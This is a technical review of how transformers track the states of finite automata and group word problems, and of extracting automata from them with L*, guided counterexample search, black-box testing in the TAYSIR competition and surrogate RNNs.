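Yang and colleagues show that hard-attention transformers with sinusoidal position encodings of rational frequency recognise exactly the regular languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. The encodings let the transformers recognise Length modulo q, which depends only on the index of the last position, but not Parity. Yang and colleagues see the exclusion of Parity as a strength of their model because transformers failed to learn it in earlier experiments, although soft-attention transformers that compute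 it exist.

### Transformers that track only a class of states

In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) examined which solutions training finds. In their task, every symbol is a reversible move, such as a shuffle of a row of cups, and the state is the combined effect of all the moves so far. The moves form a group. For S_3, the group of shuffles of three cups, there are six possible states. In the main experiments, every element of the group was a symbol, and the transformer had to name the state after each symbol in random strings of 100 symbols.

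The groups included all those with up to 12 elements in which the order of moves matters, several larger ones with up to 125 elements, and three infinite ones. The standard model had four layers, a residual stream 256 numbers wide and about 3.2 million parameters. Zhang and Li usually trained it three times per group.

The transformers named the state correctly for the first few symbols, then their accuracy fell to a level that depended on the group. To explain these levels, Zhang and Li sort the states into classes. Two states belong to the same class if the same symbols, read in different orders, can lead to either one. The class therefore depends only on how often each symbol has occurred. In S_3, one class contains the three arrangements reached by an even number of swaps, and the other contains the three reached by an odd number. The classes are the cosets of the commutator subgroup,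 and together they form a smaller group called the abelianization.

The table shows the range of results across training runs for positions 17 to 100. The last column gives the accuracy of choosing at random within the right class.

| Group | States | States per class | Right class | Right state, if the class is right | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C_8, eighth-turns of a circle | 8 | 1 | 98.5–99.5% | 100% | 100% |
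| D_4, symmetries of a square | 8 | 2 | 99.9–100.0% | 50.0–50.1% | 50% |
| S_3, shuffles of three objects | 6 | 3 | 99.9% | 33.3–33.4% | 33.3% |
| A_4, even shuffles of four objects | 12 | 4 | 100.0% | 25.0% | 25% |
| SL(2,3), a group of matrices | 24 | 8 | 99.9–100.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| S_4, shuffles of four objects | 24 | 12 | 99.8–100.0% | 8.3–8.4% | 8.3% |
| S_5, shuffles of five objects | 120 | 60 | 79.4–100.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
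| A_5, even shuffles of five objects | 60 | 60 | only one class | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The match is very close. A_4 and SL(2,3) both have three classes, so their difference in accuracy comes from the size of the classes, not the number. The output probabilities support the same reading. On A_4, one model put 0.05% of its probability outside the right class and spread the rest almost evenly over the four states inside it.

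Zhang and Li then tested whether the order of the symbols affected the networks' outputs by shuffling the prefix at each position. In 28 runs on seven groups, shuffling had very little effect beyond the stretch that the model tracked exactly. They also proved that, from the third symbol on, the class is all that a predictor can always recover if it ignores order. For uniformly random symbols from a finite group, such a predictor's best possible accuracy approaches the random-choice figure as the prefix grows. In most of the 28 runs, the transformers did about as well as a network can by counting alone.

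The result for S_4 also qualifies the claim that transformers cannot learn Parity. The two classes of S_4 are the even and odd shuffles, so tracking the class means computing a parity. The trained models did this almost perfectly over 100 symbols. The learned counts were less reliable on longer strings, where the models identified the class less accurately in the cases that Zhang and Li report.

More training did not solve the problem. After five million updates, a model trained on S_4 was usually right about the full state for only the first nine symbols. S_3, A_4 and S_4 are all solvable, so constant-depth shortcuts exist for them, but the theorem does not guarantee that four layers are enough. Other training set-ups gave better results. With a larger architecture on S_3, the median length of the exactly tracked prefix rose from 6.5 symbols with three layers to 39 with twelve, though the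 deeper models also had more parameters. In another set-up, with fewer kinds of symbols, 5 of 21 runs learned classes finer than the abelianization, and for some of these groups the finer classes depend on the order of the symbols.

By contrast, all 36 runs with recurrent networks of the same size (LSTMs and GRUs) reached exact tracking on D_4, A_4 and S_4. During training, some of the networks passed through classes that no standard transformer in the survey showed. On A_5, for example, they learned to track the positions of two particular objects out of five. Each of the 20 possible pairs of positions leaves three possible states, and accuracy during this stage was close to one third.

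Classes of this kind suit a network that updates one step at a time, because the two objects' current positions and the next shuffle determine where they go. They are hard to combine in pairs, though. A summary of the second half of a string would record where its shuffles send the two objects' original places, but the first half may have moved the objects elsewhere. In group theory, classes that can be combined come from a normal subgroup, and all the classes found in 41 standard transformer checkpoints were of this type. Zhang and Li present this as an observed contrast and don't claim that the architecture forces it. They found an exception in a transformer that was partly recurrent because it fed its last-layer vectors back in at the next position.

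### Where the class lies in the activations

Zhang and Li looked for the classes in 40 trained transformers, covering eleven groups. They averaged the final activations at the 51st position for each class. The averages usually differed along only one, two or four of the 256 dimensions. The three averages for A_4 formed roughly a triangle, and the eight for C_8 roughly an octagon.

To test whether these directions affect the output, they took two strings that had reached different classes and replaced the part of the first string's final activation that lies in the small subspace with the same part of the second's. In the 39 models with at least 95% accuracy on classes, this changed the prediction to the second string's class in 93% to 100% of cases. Replacing everything outside the subspace did so in less than 1% of cases. The final activation therefore encodes the class, and the small part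 of it in the subspace controls the current prediction.

Later positions cannot read the final layer's activation, so testing whether the network carries the class forward requires intervening at a lower layer. Zhang and Li replaced the whole vector at position 51 with one from a donor string. They did this after the third of the four layers, where the last attention layer can still read it, and left the symbols and all other positions unchanged. If the network stored a class and updated it with each symbol, later predictions should have followed the donor's class as updated by the remaining symbols. At position 52, the median model followed the donor's class in 0.9% of cases and the original string's class in 96.8%. By position 71, the figures were 0.05% and 99.8%.

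In the recurrent networks, the corresponding replacement did affect later predictions. When Zhang and Li replaced three or seven dimensions of the hidden state in the A_5 networks with the donor's values, the predictions over the next 50 positions followed the donor's class in 90% to 99.9% of cases.

The transformer test has two limits. Even at position 51, the replacement after the third layer did not always change the prediction (its success rate ranged from 29% to 100%), so it did not reliably install the donor's class. The test also replaced only one position, and a class that depends on information spread over many positions would not change as a result.

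Another experiment gives direct evidence of such spreading. It used three-layer transformers that had learned D_4 almost perfectly from strings of two symbols, a quarter-turn r and a reflection s. A reflection reverses the direction of later turns, so the order of the symbols matters, but three parities still determine the state for a string of any length: whether the number of r's is odd, whether the number of s's is odd, and whether the number of r's at even positions is odd. For example, rs and sr contain the same symbols but differ in the third parity, because the r is at position 1 in the first string and position 2 in the second.

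Linear regressions on the input to the last layer recovered the running counts, separately for odd and even positions, but the parities of those counts could not be recovered until the final layer. Zhang and Li then made donor strings by changing one symbol at an odd position and one at an even position. They replaced the vectors at all the odd positions of the original string with the donor's. The output moved only towards the answer for the odd-position change, and it moved further as they replaced more positions. If each position had stored the state reached so far, the result should have depended on which change came later in the string. When they also replaced the vector at the position giving the answer, the output switched to the answer for the odd-position change in 76% to 100% of cases at positions 32 and 64 in eight models. In a preregistered repeat on two new models, one met all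 18 criteria and the other met 14.

These transformers compute the correct state at every position from counts distributed over the prefix. No single earlier vector serves as the previous state.

### When the model writes its states down

A transformer can avoid this problem by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a model similar to GPT-2 to read the symbols m_1 to m_n and then write the states q_1 to q_n one at a time. To write q_i, the model only needs to apply the one-step function δ to the state q_(i−1) and the symbol m_i, which are both already in the text.

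The experiments used three groups with 60 elements each: counting modulo 60; the solvable group A_4 × Z_5, in which order matters; and A_5, which is not solvable. When it wrote out its steps, the model learned all three almost perfectly, on strings with up to 100 times as many symbols as the model had layers. Standard transformers of the same depth and width failed on the longer strings.

To find which parts of the network were responsible, the researchers paired each prompt with another that led to a different next state. They replaced the output of one attention head or feedforward layer with its value from the second prompt, and measured how much the probabilities of the two states changed. On A_5, the first feedforward layer mattered at the position of m_i, and the late feedforward layers mattered at the position of q_(i−1). The last layer accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct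 state's score. Individual attention heads had little effect in this test, although some moved information from m_i to the position of q_(i−1).

Each of the 60 states can arise from 60 combinations of a previous state and a symbol. Many neurons in the late layers were active mainly on the combinations leading to one particular state. The researchers could assign 90.0% of the neurons in the last layer to a state in this way, and 79.6% and 38.7% in the two layers before it. They also compared the sets N and N' of neurons active on two prompts, using the overlap

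|N ∩ N'| / |N ∪ N'|

The average overlap was close to 1 for prompts leading to the same state and close to 0 for prompts leading to different states.

The neurons sit just below the output layer, so this mainly shows that the network expresses the next state clearly. Inserting errors into the text gives better evidence about what carries the state. The model was getting its current state from the last one it had written, since accuracy fell to 1.7% when q_(i−1) was false, while a false state anywhere earlier hardly affected the next prediction.

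Training on text with such errors raised that figure to 89.6%. Linear probes could then recover the true previous state from the network's activations even when the written state was wrong, so a model can learn to carry the state there as well. Written steps did not make the model reliable at all lengths. In one test, a model trained on strings of up to 20 symbols was 99% accurate at length 20, 53% at length 23 and 0% at length 30, while an LSTM remained perfect.

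In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) first trained transformers to write out every state, then removed the states from the training data one by one until the network had to give the final state directly. A single layer can perform each update when the states are written out. Without them, the network could in principle spread the updates over as many layers as there are symbols, or switch to a shortcut.

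The results suggest that the models use the shortcut. Some four-layer models learned to simulate 25 steps, far too many for one layer per step. With the number of parameters held fixed, wide models succeeded more consistently than deep ones. Accuracy on strings from a different distribution also tended to fall as written steps were removed. Among machines that count modulo n, those with a prime n were hardest to learn without written steps. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that transformers can represent a counter compactly when n splits into small prime powers, and they conjecture that this is related to the difference in difficulty.

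### What this means for extraction

A transformer can give the right state at every position without computing the states one after another. The arrows of an extracted machine can therefore describe the network's behaviour correctly without matching any step inside the network.

The extracted machine can also depend on the length of the strings used to extract it. On S_4, the standard models of Zhang and Li mostly output the right state on very short strings. Every state can be reached from the start with one symbol, so a method that tested only very short strings would recover most of a 24-state machine. On strings of 50 symbols, the same networks distinguish only even shuffles from odd ones, which takes two states. Clustering their final activations at that length would probably also give two groups instead of 24.

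Results on very short strings can also mislead. Zhang and Li's standard models used rotary position encodings and had no start marker. When a string repeats one symbol, attention in these models averages identical vectors, so the output is the same at every position regardless of the weights. The models therefore cannot give different answers for 1 and 11, as Parity requires. Adriaensen and Maene use a start marker, which removes this obstacle.

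## How does the L* algorithm extract a machine from a transformer?

L* learns a DFA from the answers to queries. Dana Angluin published it in 1987 as a general method for learning regular languages, and Weiss and colleagues later applied it to recurrent networks. Because it uses only the answers, it can extract a machine from a transformer even if the transformer never computes one state from the previous one. The hard part is checking whether the extracted machine is correct.

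### Queries and the observation table

In L*, a "teacher" is any system that can answer two types of query about an unknown language. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA accepts exactly that language. If it does not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

L* records the answers to membership queries in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix. The entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix is in the language, and 0 otherwise. A set S contains the prefixes that represent states, and the table has a row for every prefix in S and every one-symbol extension of those prefixes. At the start, S and the set of suffixes, E, contain only the empty string ε.

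Two prefixes with different rows are not equivalent, because the continuation in at least one column tells them apart. If their rows match, they may be equivalent, or the columns may not yet include a continuation that separates them. L* treats them as the same state until it finds such a continuation.

The table defines a DFA once it meets two conditions:

- It is closed if the row of every extension also occurs as the row of a prefix in S. An extension with a new row represents a state that S lacks, so L* adds it to S.
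- It is consistent if any two prefixes in S with the same row still have matching rows after one adds the same symbol to both. If adding σ leads to rows that differ in column e, L* adds σe as a new column, which separates the two prefixes.

Each distinct row in S then becomes a state. The row of ε is the start state, states with a 1 in column ε are accepting, and the symbol σ leads from the row of s to the row of sσ.

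### A run on D_1

For example, suppose L* is learning D_1, the language `(01)*`, from a teacher that makes no mistakes. The first table has rows for ε, 0 and 1, with entries 1, 0 and 0. It is not closed, because the only prefix in S is ε, and its entry is 1, not 0. L* adds the prefix 0 to S and queries the teacher on 00 and 01.

| Prefix | In S? | Column ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 1 |
| 0 | yes | 0 |
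| 1 | no | 0 |
| 00 | no | 0 |
| 01 | no | 1 |

This table is closed and consistent, so it defines a machine with two states. From the accepting start state, either symbol leads to the rejecting state. From there, a 0 keeps the machine in the same state and a 1 returns it to the start. The machine correctly accepts 01 and 0101 but wrongly accepts 11, because the prefixes 0 and 1 lead to the same state.

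Suppose the teacher returns 11 as the counterexample. L* adds 11 and its prefix 1 to S, which makes the table inconsistent. The prefixes 0 and 1 have the same row, but appending 1 to each gives 01, whose entry is 1, and 11, whose entry is 0. L* therefore adds the column "1".

| Prefix | In S? | Column ε | Column 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 1 | 0 | outside the brackets |
| 0 | yes | 0 | 1 | inside a bracket |
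| 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | garbage |
| 11 | yes | 0 | 0 | garbage |
| 00 | no | 0 | 0 | garbage |
| 01 | no | 1 | 0 | outside the brackets |
| 10 | no | 0 | 0 | garbage |
| 110 | no | 0 | 0 | garbage |
| 111 | no | 0 | 0 | garbage |

The new column separates "inside a bracket" from "garbage", and the table now gives the correct three-state machine. The run takes two equivalence queries, plus membership queries about 14 different strings.

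L* has several versions. The one above, which Adriaensen and Maene describe, adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to S. Weiss and colleagues describe another that adds a suffix of the counterexample directly to the columns. In that version, no two prefixes in S ever have the same row, so the table is always consistent.

Every counterexample leads to at least one new state, and the proposed machine never has more states than the smallest DFA for the language. If the language is regular and the teacher is always right, L* therefore finds the smallest DFA, which has |Q| states, after at most |Q| equivalence queries.

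### What a transformer can answer

A membership query is easy to answer by running the transformer on the string and reading the label at the last position. The answer reflects the transformer's behaviour, so if the transformer has learned the wrong language, the target of L* is a machine that describes that language.

An equivalence query is much harder to answer, because the transformer and the proposed machine could differ on any of infinitely many strings. In practice, the teacher can only search for a string on which they disagree. Any counterexample it finds is certain, since running the transformer on that string confirms it. If the search finds none, L* stops, but the machine could still be wrong.

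Testing random strings is the simplest way to search for counterexamples, but it works badly when the machine and the network rarely disagree. Weiss and colleagues showed this with two recurrent networks trained on balanced brackets mixed with the letters a to z. Most random strings over these 28 symbols are unbalanced, so even a machine that handles only shallow nesting classifies them correctly. In 400 seconds, random search led to machines that were correct up to a nesting depth of two for one network and three for the other. In one run, it found `))` and then took 32.6 seconds to find `(()i)ma`, its last counterexample. A search guided by the network's hidden states found `(())`, `((()))` and so on within seconds, and led to machines that were correct up to a depth of eight for both networks.

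### Searching through regions of activations

Adriaensen and Maene apply this guided search to one-layer transformers, using the final activation in place of the hidden state. They take the vector after layer normalisation, which fixes its length at √d (4 for a residual stream 16 numbers wide), so only its direction can vary. Because the output layer computes the label from this vector alone, one can always divide the space into regions whose vectors all have the same label.

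The regions are the states of a second machine, which the search compares with the one L* has proposed. The search is breadth-first and starts with the empty string. When a prefix w reaches a new region, the program runs the transformer on w followed by each symbol and records the regions of the resulting activations as the new region's transitions. It follows the same symbols in the proposed machine. It does not continue from a region it has already explored, so the search ends when no new regions appear.

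Two kinds of conflict can interrupt the search:

- The transformer and the proposed machine give different labels to a prefix. The prefix is then a counterexample, and the program returns it to L*.
- Two prefixes u and v fall in the same region but reach different states of the proposed machine. That machine has no redundant states, so there is a suffix s after which it gives u and v different labels. The program runs the transformer on us and vs. If the transformer disagrees with the proposed machine on either string, that string is a counterexample. If it agrees on both, the transformer itself treats u and v differently, so the region is too coarse and the program splits it.

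To split a region, the program trains a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary between two sets of vectors with the widest possible margin. The boundary can be curved. Each split divides only the region with the conflict, so it adds one region. A decision tree stores the boundaries, with a support vector machine at each branching point and a region at each leaf.

The two-state machine proposed for D_1 shows how this can go wrong. At first, the whole space is one region, which contains the activations of both ε and 0. The proposed machine puts these prefixes in different states, and the transformer also accepts ε and rejects 0, so the program splits the region. Suppose the split puts ε and 01 on one side, and 0, 1 and 00 on the other. The two regions now match the two states, so the search ends without trying 11, and L* returns the wrong machine. If the activation of 1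 had its own region, the search would have continued from there to 11 and found the counterexample.

Weiss and colleagues did two things to avoid accepting a small, wrong machine too early. They made the first split of the space more aggressive by dividing it along several coordinates at once, choosing those where the conflicting vectors differ most. They used ten coordinates, which can give up to 1,024 regions. They also supplied one accepted and one rejected string for the program to check at every equivalence query.

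In a recurrent network, the search can compute the next vector from the current vector and the next symbol. For a transformer, it has to keep the prefix and process it together with the new symbol. This is easy to program, but splitting a region may no longer resolve every conflict. In membership prediction, inequivalent prefixes such as 0 and 1 in D_1 can have the same final activation. No boundary can separate identical vectors, a problem that state prediction avoids.

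### From accept and reject to arbitrary labels

L* needs only small changes to learn a Moore machine instead of a DFA. The table contains output labels instead of ones and zeros, a membership query returns a label, and each state of the proposed machine outputs the label in the ε column of its row. Adriaensen and Maene note that this version's correctness follows from an existing variant of L* for products of Moore machines. Using Moore machines lets them apply the same extraction method to membership, state and next-symbol prediction.

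The choice of labels strongly affects how hard extraction is. With state labels, the rows for 0 and 1 in D_1 differ from the start, because one contains "inside" and the other "garbage". The table is closed and consistent after queries about seven strings (ε, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11), without any counterexample. In general, the first table needs |Q|·|Σ| + 1 strings, each with at most |Q| symbols. If the transformer labels these strings correctly, the first machine L* builds is the target, and the equivalence search can find a counterexample only if the transformer mislabels another string.

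### The state-prediction experiment

The 2025 version of Adriaensen and Maene's paper tests the method on transformers that predict states. Each transformer had one layer, four attention heads and a 16-dimensional residual stream. Adriaensen and Maene trained three transformers per language on 10,000 strings of length 32, tested them on strings of length 100, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds.

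The models almost certainly used a causal mask. The paper doesn't mention one and calls the models encoder-only, which usually means that attention has no causal mask. However, it explains that learning from the predictions at all positions effectively trains the network on every prefix of each string, which makes sense only with a causal mask.

| Language | Runs that gave the target machine |
|---|---|
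| Ones | 3 of 3 |
| First | 2 of 3 |
| G_2 | 3 of 3 |
| G_3 | 3 of 3 |
| D_1 | 3 of 3 |
| D_2 | 3 of 3 |
| Parity | 2 of 3 |

L* thus extracted the target machine in 19 of 21 runs. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that extraction succeeded whenever the transformer had learned the language. This is encouraging, but state labels make the task easy for L*, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method finds states that share a label.

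L* also works poorly on transformers that make occasional mistakes, because it treats every label as exact. If a transformer mislabels one long string, L* adds states to reproduce the mistake, and the larger table requires more queries, which can reveal further mistakes. When time runs out, the program returns the latest proposed machine. Adriaensen and Maene found that such a machine was large but described the transformer slightly better than the target machine did.

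Weiss and colleagues had the same problem with a recurrent network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the search found that it accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the next refinement ran out of time.

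Conversely, the search can accept a simple machine even though the transformer makes many mistakes. The 2024 version of Adriaensen and Maene's paper includes the language of even-length strings of zeros. The extracted machines had the correct two states and matched the transformers perfectly on strings of length 10, but their agreement score was only 0.638 on strings of length 100. (This appears to be an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because it equals the transformers' F1 score against the target.) The breadth-first search tends to miss such mistakes because it reaches each region by a short prefix and does not continue when a longer prefix leads to the same region. The two correct Parity machines likewise do not prove that the networks compute parity on long strings.

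### Extraction from inputs and outputs alone

One can also search for counterexamples without looking at any activations. The two teams whose reports describe their methods for the 2023 TAYSIR competition did this. Participants in the competition tried to replace trained networks with simpler models. *TAYSIR Competition*, by the organisers Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), reports that seven teams submitted models. The competition had 11 networks for binary classification and 10 for language modelling, but only one in each group was a transformer.

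The organisers scored each submission by how closely it matched the network's outputs and by how much memory and computing time it used. For the classification networks, they also supplied a simple baseline that clustered a network's hidden states. It found the transitions by setting the hidden state to the centre of a cluster and feeding in one symbol. This method requires a recurrent network, and the organisers list no baseline result for the transformer in this group.

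Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023), the overall winners, used two learning algorithms in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. L* explores a system's behaviour systematically and needs few equivalence queries, so it depends less on the quality of the search for counterexamples. KV, by Kearns and Vazirani, needs about as many rounds as the machine has states, which makes it easy to stop early when no finite machine can match the network exactly.

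To answer equivalence queries, Muškardin and colleagues used conformance testing, a technique from software engineering. The tester uses the proposed machine to choose strings that lead to its different states, then checks whether the network continues as the machine predicts. They also tested every proposed machine on the validation strings supplied by the organisers.

In *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) describe a simpler search with random strings. For the classification transformer, they used strings of 22 symbols and aimed to be 99% confident that the machine was wrong on at most 1% of such strings. A single test of this kind needs at least 459 strings without a disagreement, because 0.99^459 is just below 0.01. The guarantee covers only strings drawn in the same way, so the machine may be wrong more often on much longer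 strings or on rare patterns.

The language-modelling task required another step because the network returned a number between 0 and 1 instead of a label. Muškardin and colleagues sorted the outputs for the validation strings, divided them into groups of equal size (20 for the transformer) and used each group as one label. The extracted Moore machine then predicted the average value of the group.

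| | Classification transformer | Language-modelling transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | an artificial language with 64 symbols | natural-language data with 33 symbols |
| Layers, heads, width | 1, 6, 12 | 8, 8, 256 |
| Causal mask | no | yes |
| Error measure | share of strings with a different answer | mean squared error × 1,000,000 |
| Muškardin and colleagues | 2 states, error 0 | 1,412 states, error 0.144 |
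| Mayr and colleagues | 2 states, error 0 | 218 states, error 0.183 |

Both teams matched the classification transformer perfectly on the test set, but the machine was very simple. Mayr and colleagues needed only one equivalence query and 129 membership queries. With 64 symbols, that is exactly the number needed to fill a table with two prefixes in S and only the column ε (1 + 2 × 64). L* therefore built the machine from strings of at most two symbols, and the random test found no counterexample. Muškardin and colleagues placed third on this task because their submission used more memory. The memory scores had little to do with extraction, since even an empty submission used about as much memory as theirs.

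For one of the recurrent networks, the result depended heavily on the search for counterexamples. Mayr and colleagues extracted a machine with two states, while Muškardin and colleagues extracted one with 18. On the competition's test set, the two-state machine disagreed with the network on about 1 string in 100,000, and the 18-state machine on about 2. Stronger testing found many more counterexamples to the 18-state machine, which made it grow substantially. Muškardin and colleagues suspect that the network was trained on a regular language but did not learn it for all strings.

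For the language-modelling transformer, they stopped after 200 rounds with 1,412 states. The learner was probably L*, because KV would have added only about one state per round. The 218-state machine of Mayr and colleagues did not pass their random test. The organisers' baseline for this task, a weighted automaton, had an error of 0.200, so the winning machine reduced the error by only 28%. All the errors are tiny in absolute terms because the probabilities were so small, so it is hard to tell how closely any machine matched the transformer.

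## Does extraction need a recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer?

L* can query a transformer directly, so it doesn't need a recurrent network. Zhang, Wei and Sun still use one in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* because their transformers have no one-step update from one state to the next. They train a surrogate RNN, which has such an update, to imitate the transformer, then extract a DFA from the surrogate. But the surrogate can differ from the transformer, and where it does, L* learns the surrogate's behaviour.

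### Training the surrogate

Zhang, Wei and Sun use a BERT-style encoder and take the vector of its summary token as the state. Let s(w) be this vector for a string w, and let h(w) be the surrogate's hidden vector after reading w one symbol at a time. Apart from the weights on the terms, the surrogate's training loss is

L = L_answer + L_vector

The first term is large when the surrogate and the transformer give different answers to w. Training on this term alone makes the surrogate behave like the transformer on the training strings, but the surrogate can organise its hidden vectors in any way that gives those answers.

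The second term grows with the distance between h(w) and s(w), and it is the only part of the method that ties the surrogate's states to anything inside the transformer. A recurrent network computes h(wσ) from only h(w) and the next symbol σ. To match the transformer's vectors on both w and wσ, the surrogate must therefore learn a one-step rule that maps s(w) and σ to s(wσ).

Such a rule may not exist. In D_1, for example, a perfect classifier could give the prefixes 0 and 1 the same summary vector, since it rejects both. But it must accept 01 and reject 11. A surrogate that copied the shared vector exactly would have the same hidden state after 0 and after 1, so it would give 01 and 11 the same answer. To get both answers right, it has to depart from the transformer's vectors, so it cannot minimize both terms of the loss at once.

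After training the surrogate, Zhang, Wei and Sun run L* on it, using the method that Weiss and colleagues developed for ordinary recurrent networks. From then on, they use the transformer only to check the finished DFA against it.

### How closely the DFA matches the transformer

The table gives the agreement, which is the share of test strings on which the transformer and the DFA give the same answer. For comparison, the last column shows how often a machine that rejects everything would agree with a perfect classifier on long, uniformly random strings of mixed lengths.

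| Language | Star-free? | Agreement of DFA and transformer | Always rejecting, on long random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7 | yes | 1.00 | close to 1.00 |
| Tomita 3 | no | 0.97 | close to 1.00 |
| Tomita 5 | no | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Tomita 6 | no | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Divisibility by three | no | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The four Tomita grammars with perfect agreement are exactly the star-free ones. The languages with the lowest scores in the table have machines that count in a cycle. Tomita 5 requires tracking two parities, and Tomita 6 and divisibility by three each require tracking a remainder.

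The last column shows why agreement is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of test strings. Tomita 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 have a garbage state, and a long random string almost always ends there. A quarter of random strings belong to Tomita 5, a third belong to Tomita 6, and a third are divisible by three. On random strings, a score of 0.76 for Tomita 5 or 0.69 for divisibility by three would be hardly better than rejecting everything. If half of the test strings belonged to the language, rejecting everything would score 0.50, and the same results would be much stronger evidence that the DFA captures part of what the transformer does.

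Low agreement also doesn't show which step failed. The transformer and the DFA can disagree on a string only if the transformer disagrees with the surrogate or the surrogate disagrees with the DFA. If D(a, b) is the share of strings on which a and b differ, then

D(transformer, DFA) ≤ D(transformer, surrogate) + D(surrogate, DFA)

For Tomita 5 and 6, the left side is 0.24, so the two disagreements on the right must add up to at least 0.24.

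L* with a recurrent network can handle these languages. Weiss and colleagues trained one network on each of the seven Tomita grammars and extracted the correct DFA from all seven, in under two seconds each. Their networks learned from correct labels and reached at least 99.9% accuracy on new strings. A surrogate, however, must learn from the transformer's answers, including its mistakes, and fit vectors that may not follow any one-step rule.

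Zhang, Wei and Sun tested the second loss term by training surrogates without it. On Tomita 6, agreement between the DFA and the transformer fell from 0.76 to 0.51, about what random guessing would give. This is probably because the vectors contain more information than the answers. The DFA for Tomita 6 has two rejecting states, for remainders 1 and 2, and the answer "reject" doesn't distinguish them, but the summary vector may. The result shows that matching the vectors helps the surrogate learn the transformer's behaviour, but not that the states of the DFA correspond to distinct states inside the transformer.

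### The odd result for Parity

The results for Parity are difficult to reconcile with one another:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Transformer and the correct answer | 0.50 |
| Surrogate and transformer | 0.50 |
| DFA and transformer | 0.996 |

The DFA that L* built from the surrogate's outputs matches the transformer almost perfectly, even though the transformer has not learned Parity and the surrogate has not learned to imitate the transformer.

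If all three figures refer to the same test strings, the DFA must disagree with the surrogate on about half of them, because the transformer does and the DFA differs from the transformer on only 0.4%. L* would then have produced a DFA that describes the surrogate it queried poorly but happens to describe the transformer very well.

A near-constant transformer would explain part of this. If it rejected almost every string, it would be right on about half of them, because half of all random strings have an even number of ones. A DFA that also rejected almost everything would nearly always agree with it. Other simple rules would have the same effect. A classifier that only checked whether the last symbol is a 1 would be right on half of random strings of two or more symbols, and a two-state DFA could match it exactly.

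The 2023 TAYSIR competition provides clear examples of high agreement with a poor network. Eyraud and colleagues report that one recurrent network classified only 63.9% of its test strings correctly. The second-placed team's model differed from this network on 7.25840% of strings, and the organisers' baseline differed on 92.74160%. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model always accepted and the other always rejected. A constant answer therefore seems to match this network 92.7% of the time. For another network, Mayr and colleagues tried several ways of extracting a machine, but their best submission always answered "false" and agreed with the network on 67.3% of strings.

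But a near-constant transformer does not explain the surrogate's score of 0.50. Always giving the same answer is about the easiest behaviour to imitate, so the surrogate should have matched such a transformer closely. If it accepted about half of the strings instead, L* must have stopped before detecting this. Weiss and colleagues report an example of such early stopping, in which the extraction ended with a two-state machine that did not match its network well.

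The surrogate's score may instead come from different strings, such as longer ones, or one of the numbers may be a mistake. The paper does not settle the question. That would require knowing how many states the DFA has and what share of the same test strings the transformer, the surrogate and the DFA each accept. Without that information, the 0.996 figure is not good evidence that the method works on Parity.

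### Is the surrogate necessary?

Adriaensen and Maene object that the intermediate RNN is redundant and that the extracted DFA is aligned with the RNN's state space, not the transformer's. This misalignment limits what one can conclude about the transformer from the DFA's states. Weiss and colleagues point out that when L* queries a network directly, specific inputs to that network justify every DFA state. When L* queries the RNN instead, those inputs show only that the RNN treats two prefixes differently, and the transformer may treat them alike.

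This problem is easy to check for by running the transformer on every string in the final observation table and comparing its answers with the surrogate's. For a 30-state machine over two symbols, a compact table contains fewer than 2,000 strings. But if running the transformer on all these strings afterwards is practical, so is using it as the teacher from the start.

The best evidence for the second part of the objection comes from the TAYSIR competition, held more than a year before Zhang, Wei and Sun released their paper in June 2024. Its classification transformer was a small version of DistilBERT, a bidirectional encoder that also classifies from a summary token. According to Eyraud and colleagues, three teams submitted models that matched it without error. Two of these teams, Muškardin and colleagues and Mayr and colleagues, learned their machines from the transformer's outputs alone.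 Mayr and colleagues' extraction took 16 seconds.

That transformer needed only two states, so it was an easy case. The competition also included bidirectional recurrent networks, which read each string both forwards and backwards. When a string grows by one symbol, the backward pass changes, so these networks, like bidirectional encoders, cannot simply carry over their final state. Muškardin and colleagues extracted machines with eight and five states from two of these networks, and neither machine made any errors on the test set. Learning from answers alone therefore does not require the network to have a one-step update.

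Searching the space of activations does not require a recurrent network either. Adriaensen and Maene note that the guided search works with any vectors that can be divided into regions with a single answer each. The summary vector qualifies because the classifier computes its answer from that vector.

### What a surrogate can offer

The best practical argument for a surrogate is speed. A bidirectional encoder must process each prefix from the beginning, while a recurrent network needs only one more step for each new symbol. To get a vector for every prefix of a 100-symbol string, each attention head computes about 350,000 weights, whereas the surrogate takes 100 steps. This difference could matter for a large encoder or a long search. For small networks and short strings, training the surrogate may well take longer than querying the transformer.

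A surrogate also makes it possible to use methods that set the hidden state directly, such as the TAYSIR organisers' clustering baseline.

Imitation might also remove the rare transformer mistakes that lead L* to add extra states. A surrogate that learned only the transformer's general pattern could lead to a small, readable DFA. However, that DFA would omit the mistakes the surrogate had removed, which matter to anyone looking for the transformer's errors.

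The vector loss could help test whether the transformer's summary vectors behave like states, which direct queries about accepted strings cannot do. If a surrogate predicts the vectors accurately on new strings, then each vector and the next symbol largely determine the following vector, as they would for states, even though the transformer does not compute one vector from another. If no surrogate can do this, treating the vectors as states is probably a mistake.

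### Does a large machine mean that the transformer memorised?

For some languages whose true DFA has fewer than ten states, the method produced machines with about 30. Zhang, Wei and Sun take their size as evidence that the transformer memorised its training data instead of learning the rule. This is possible, but the number of states is weak evidence for it.

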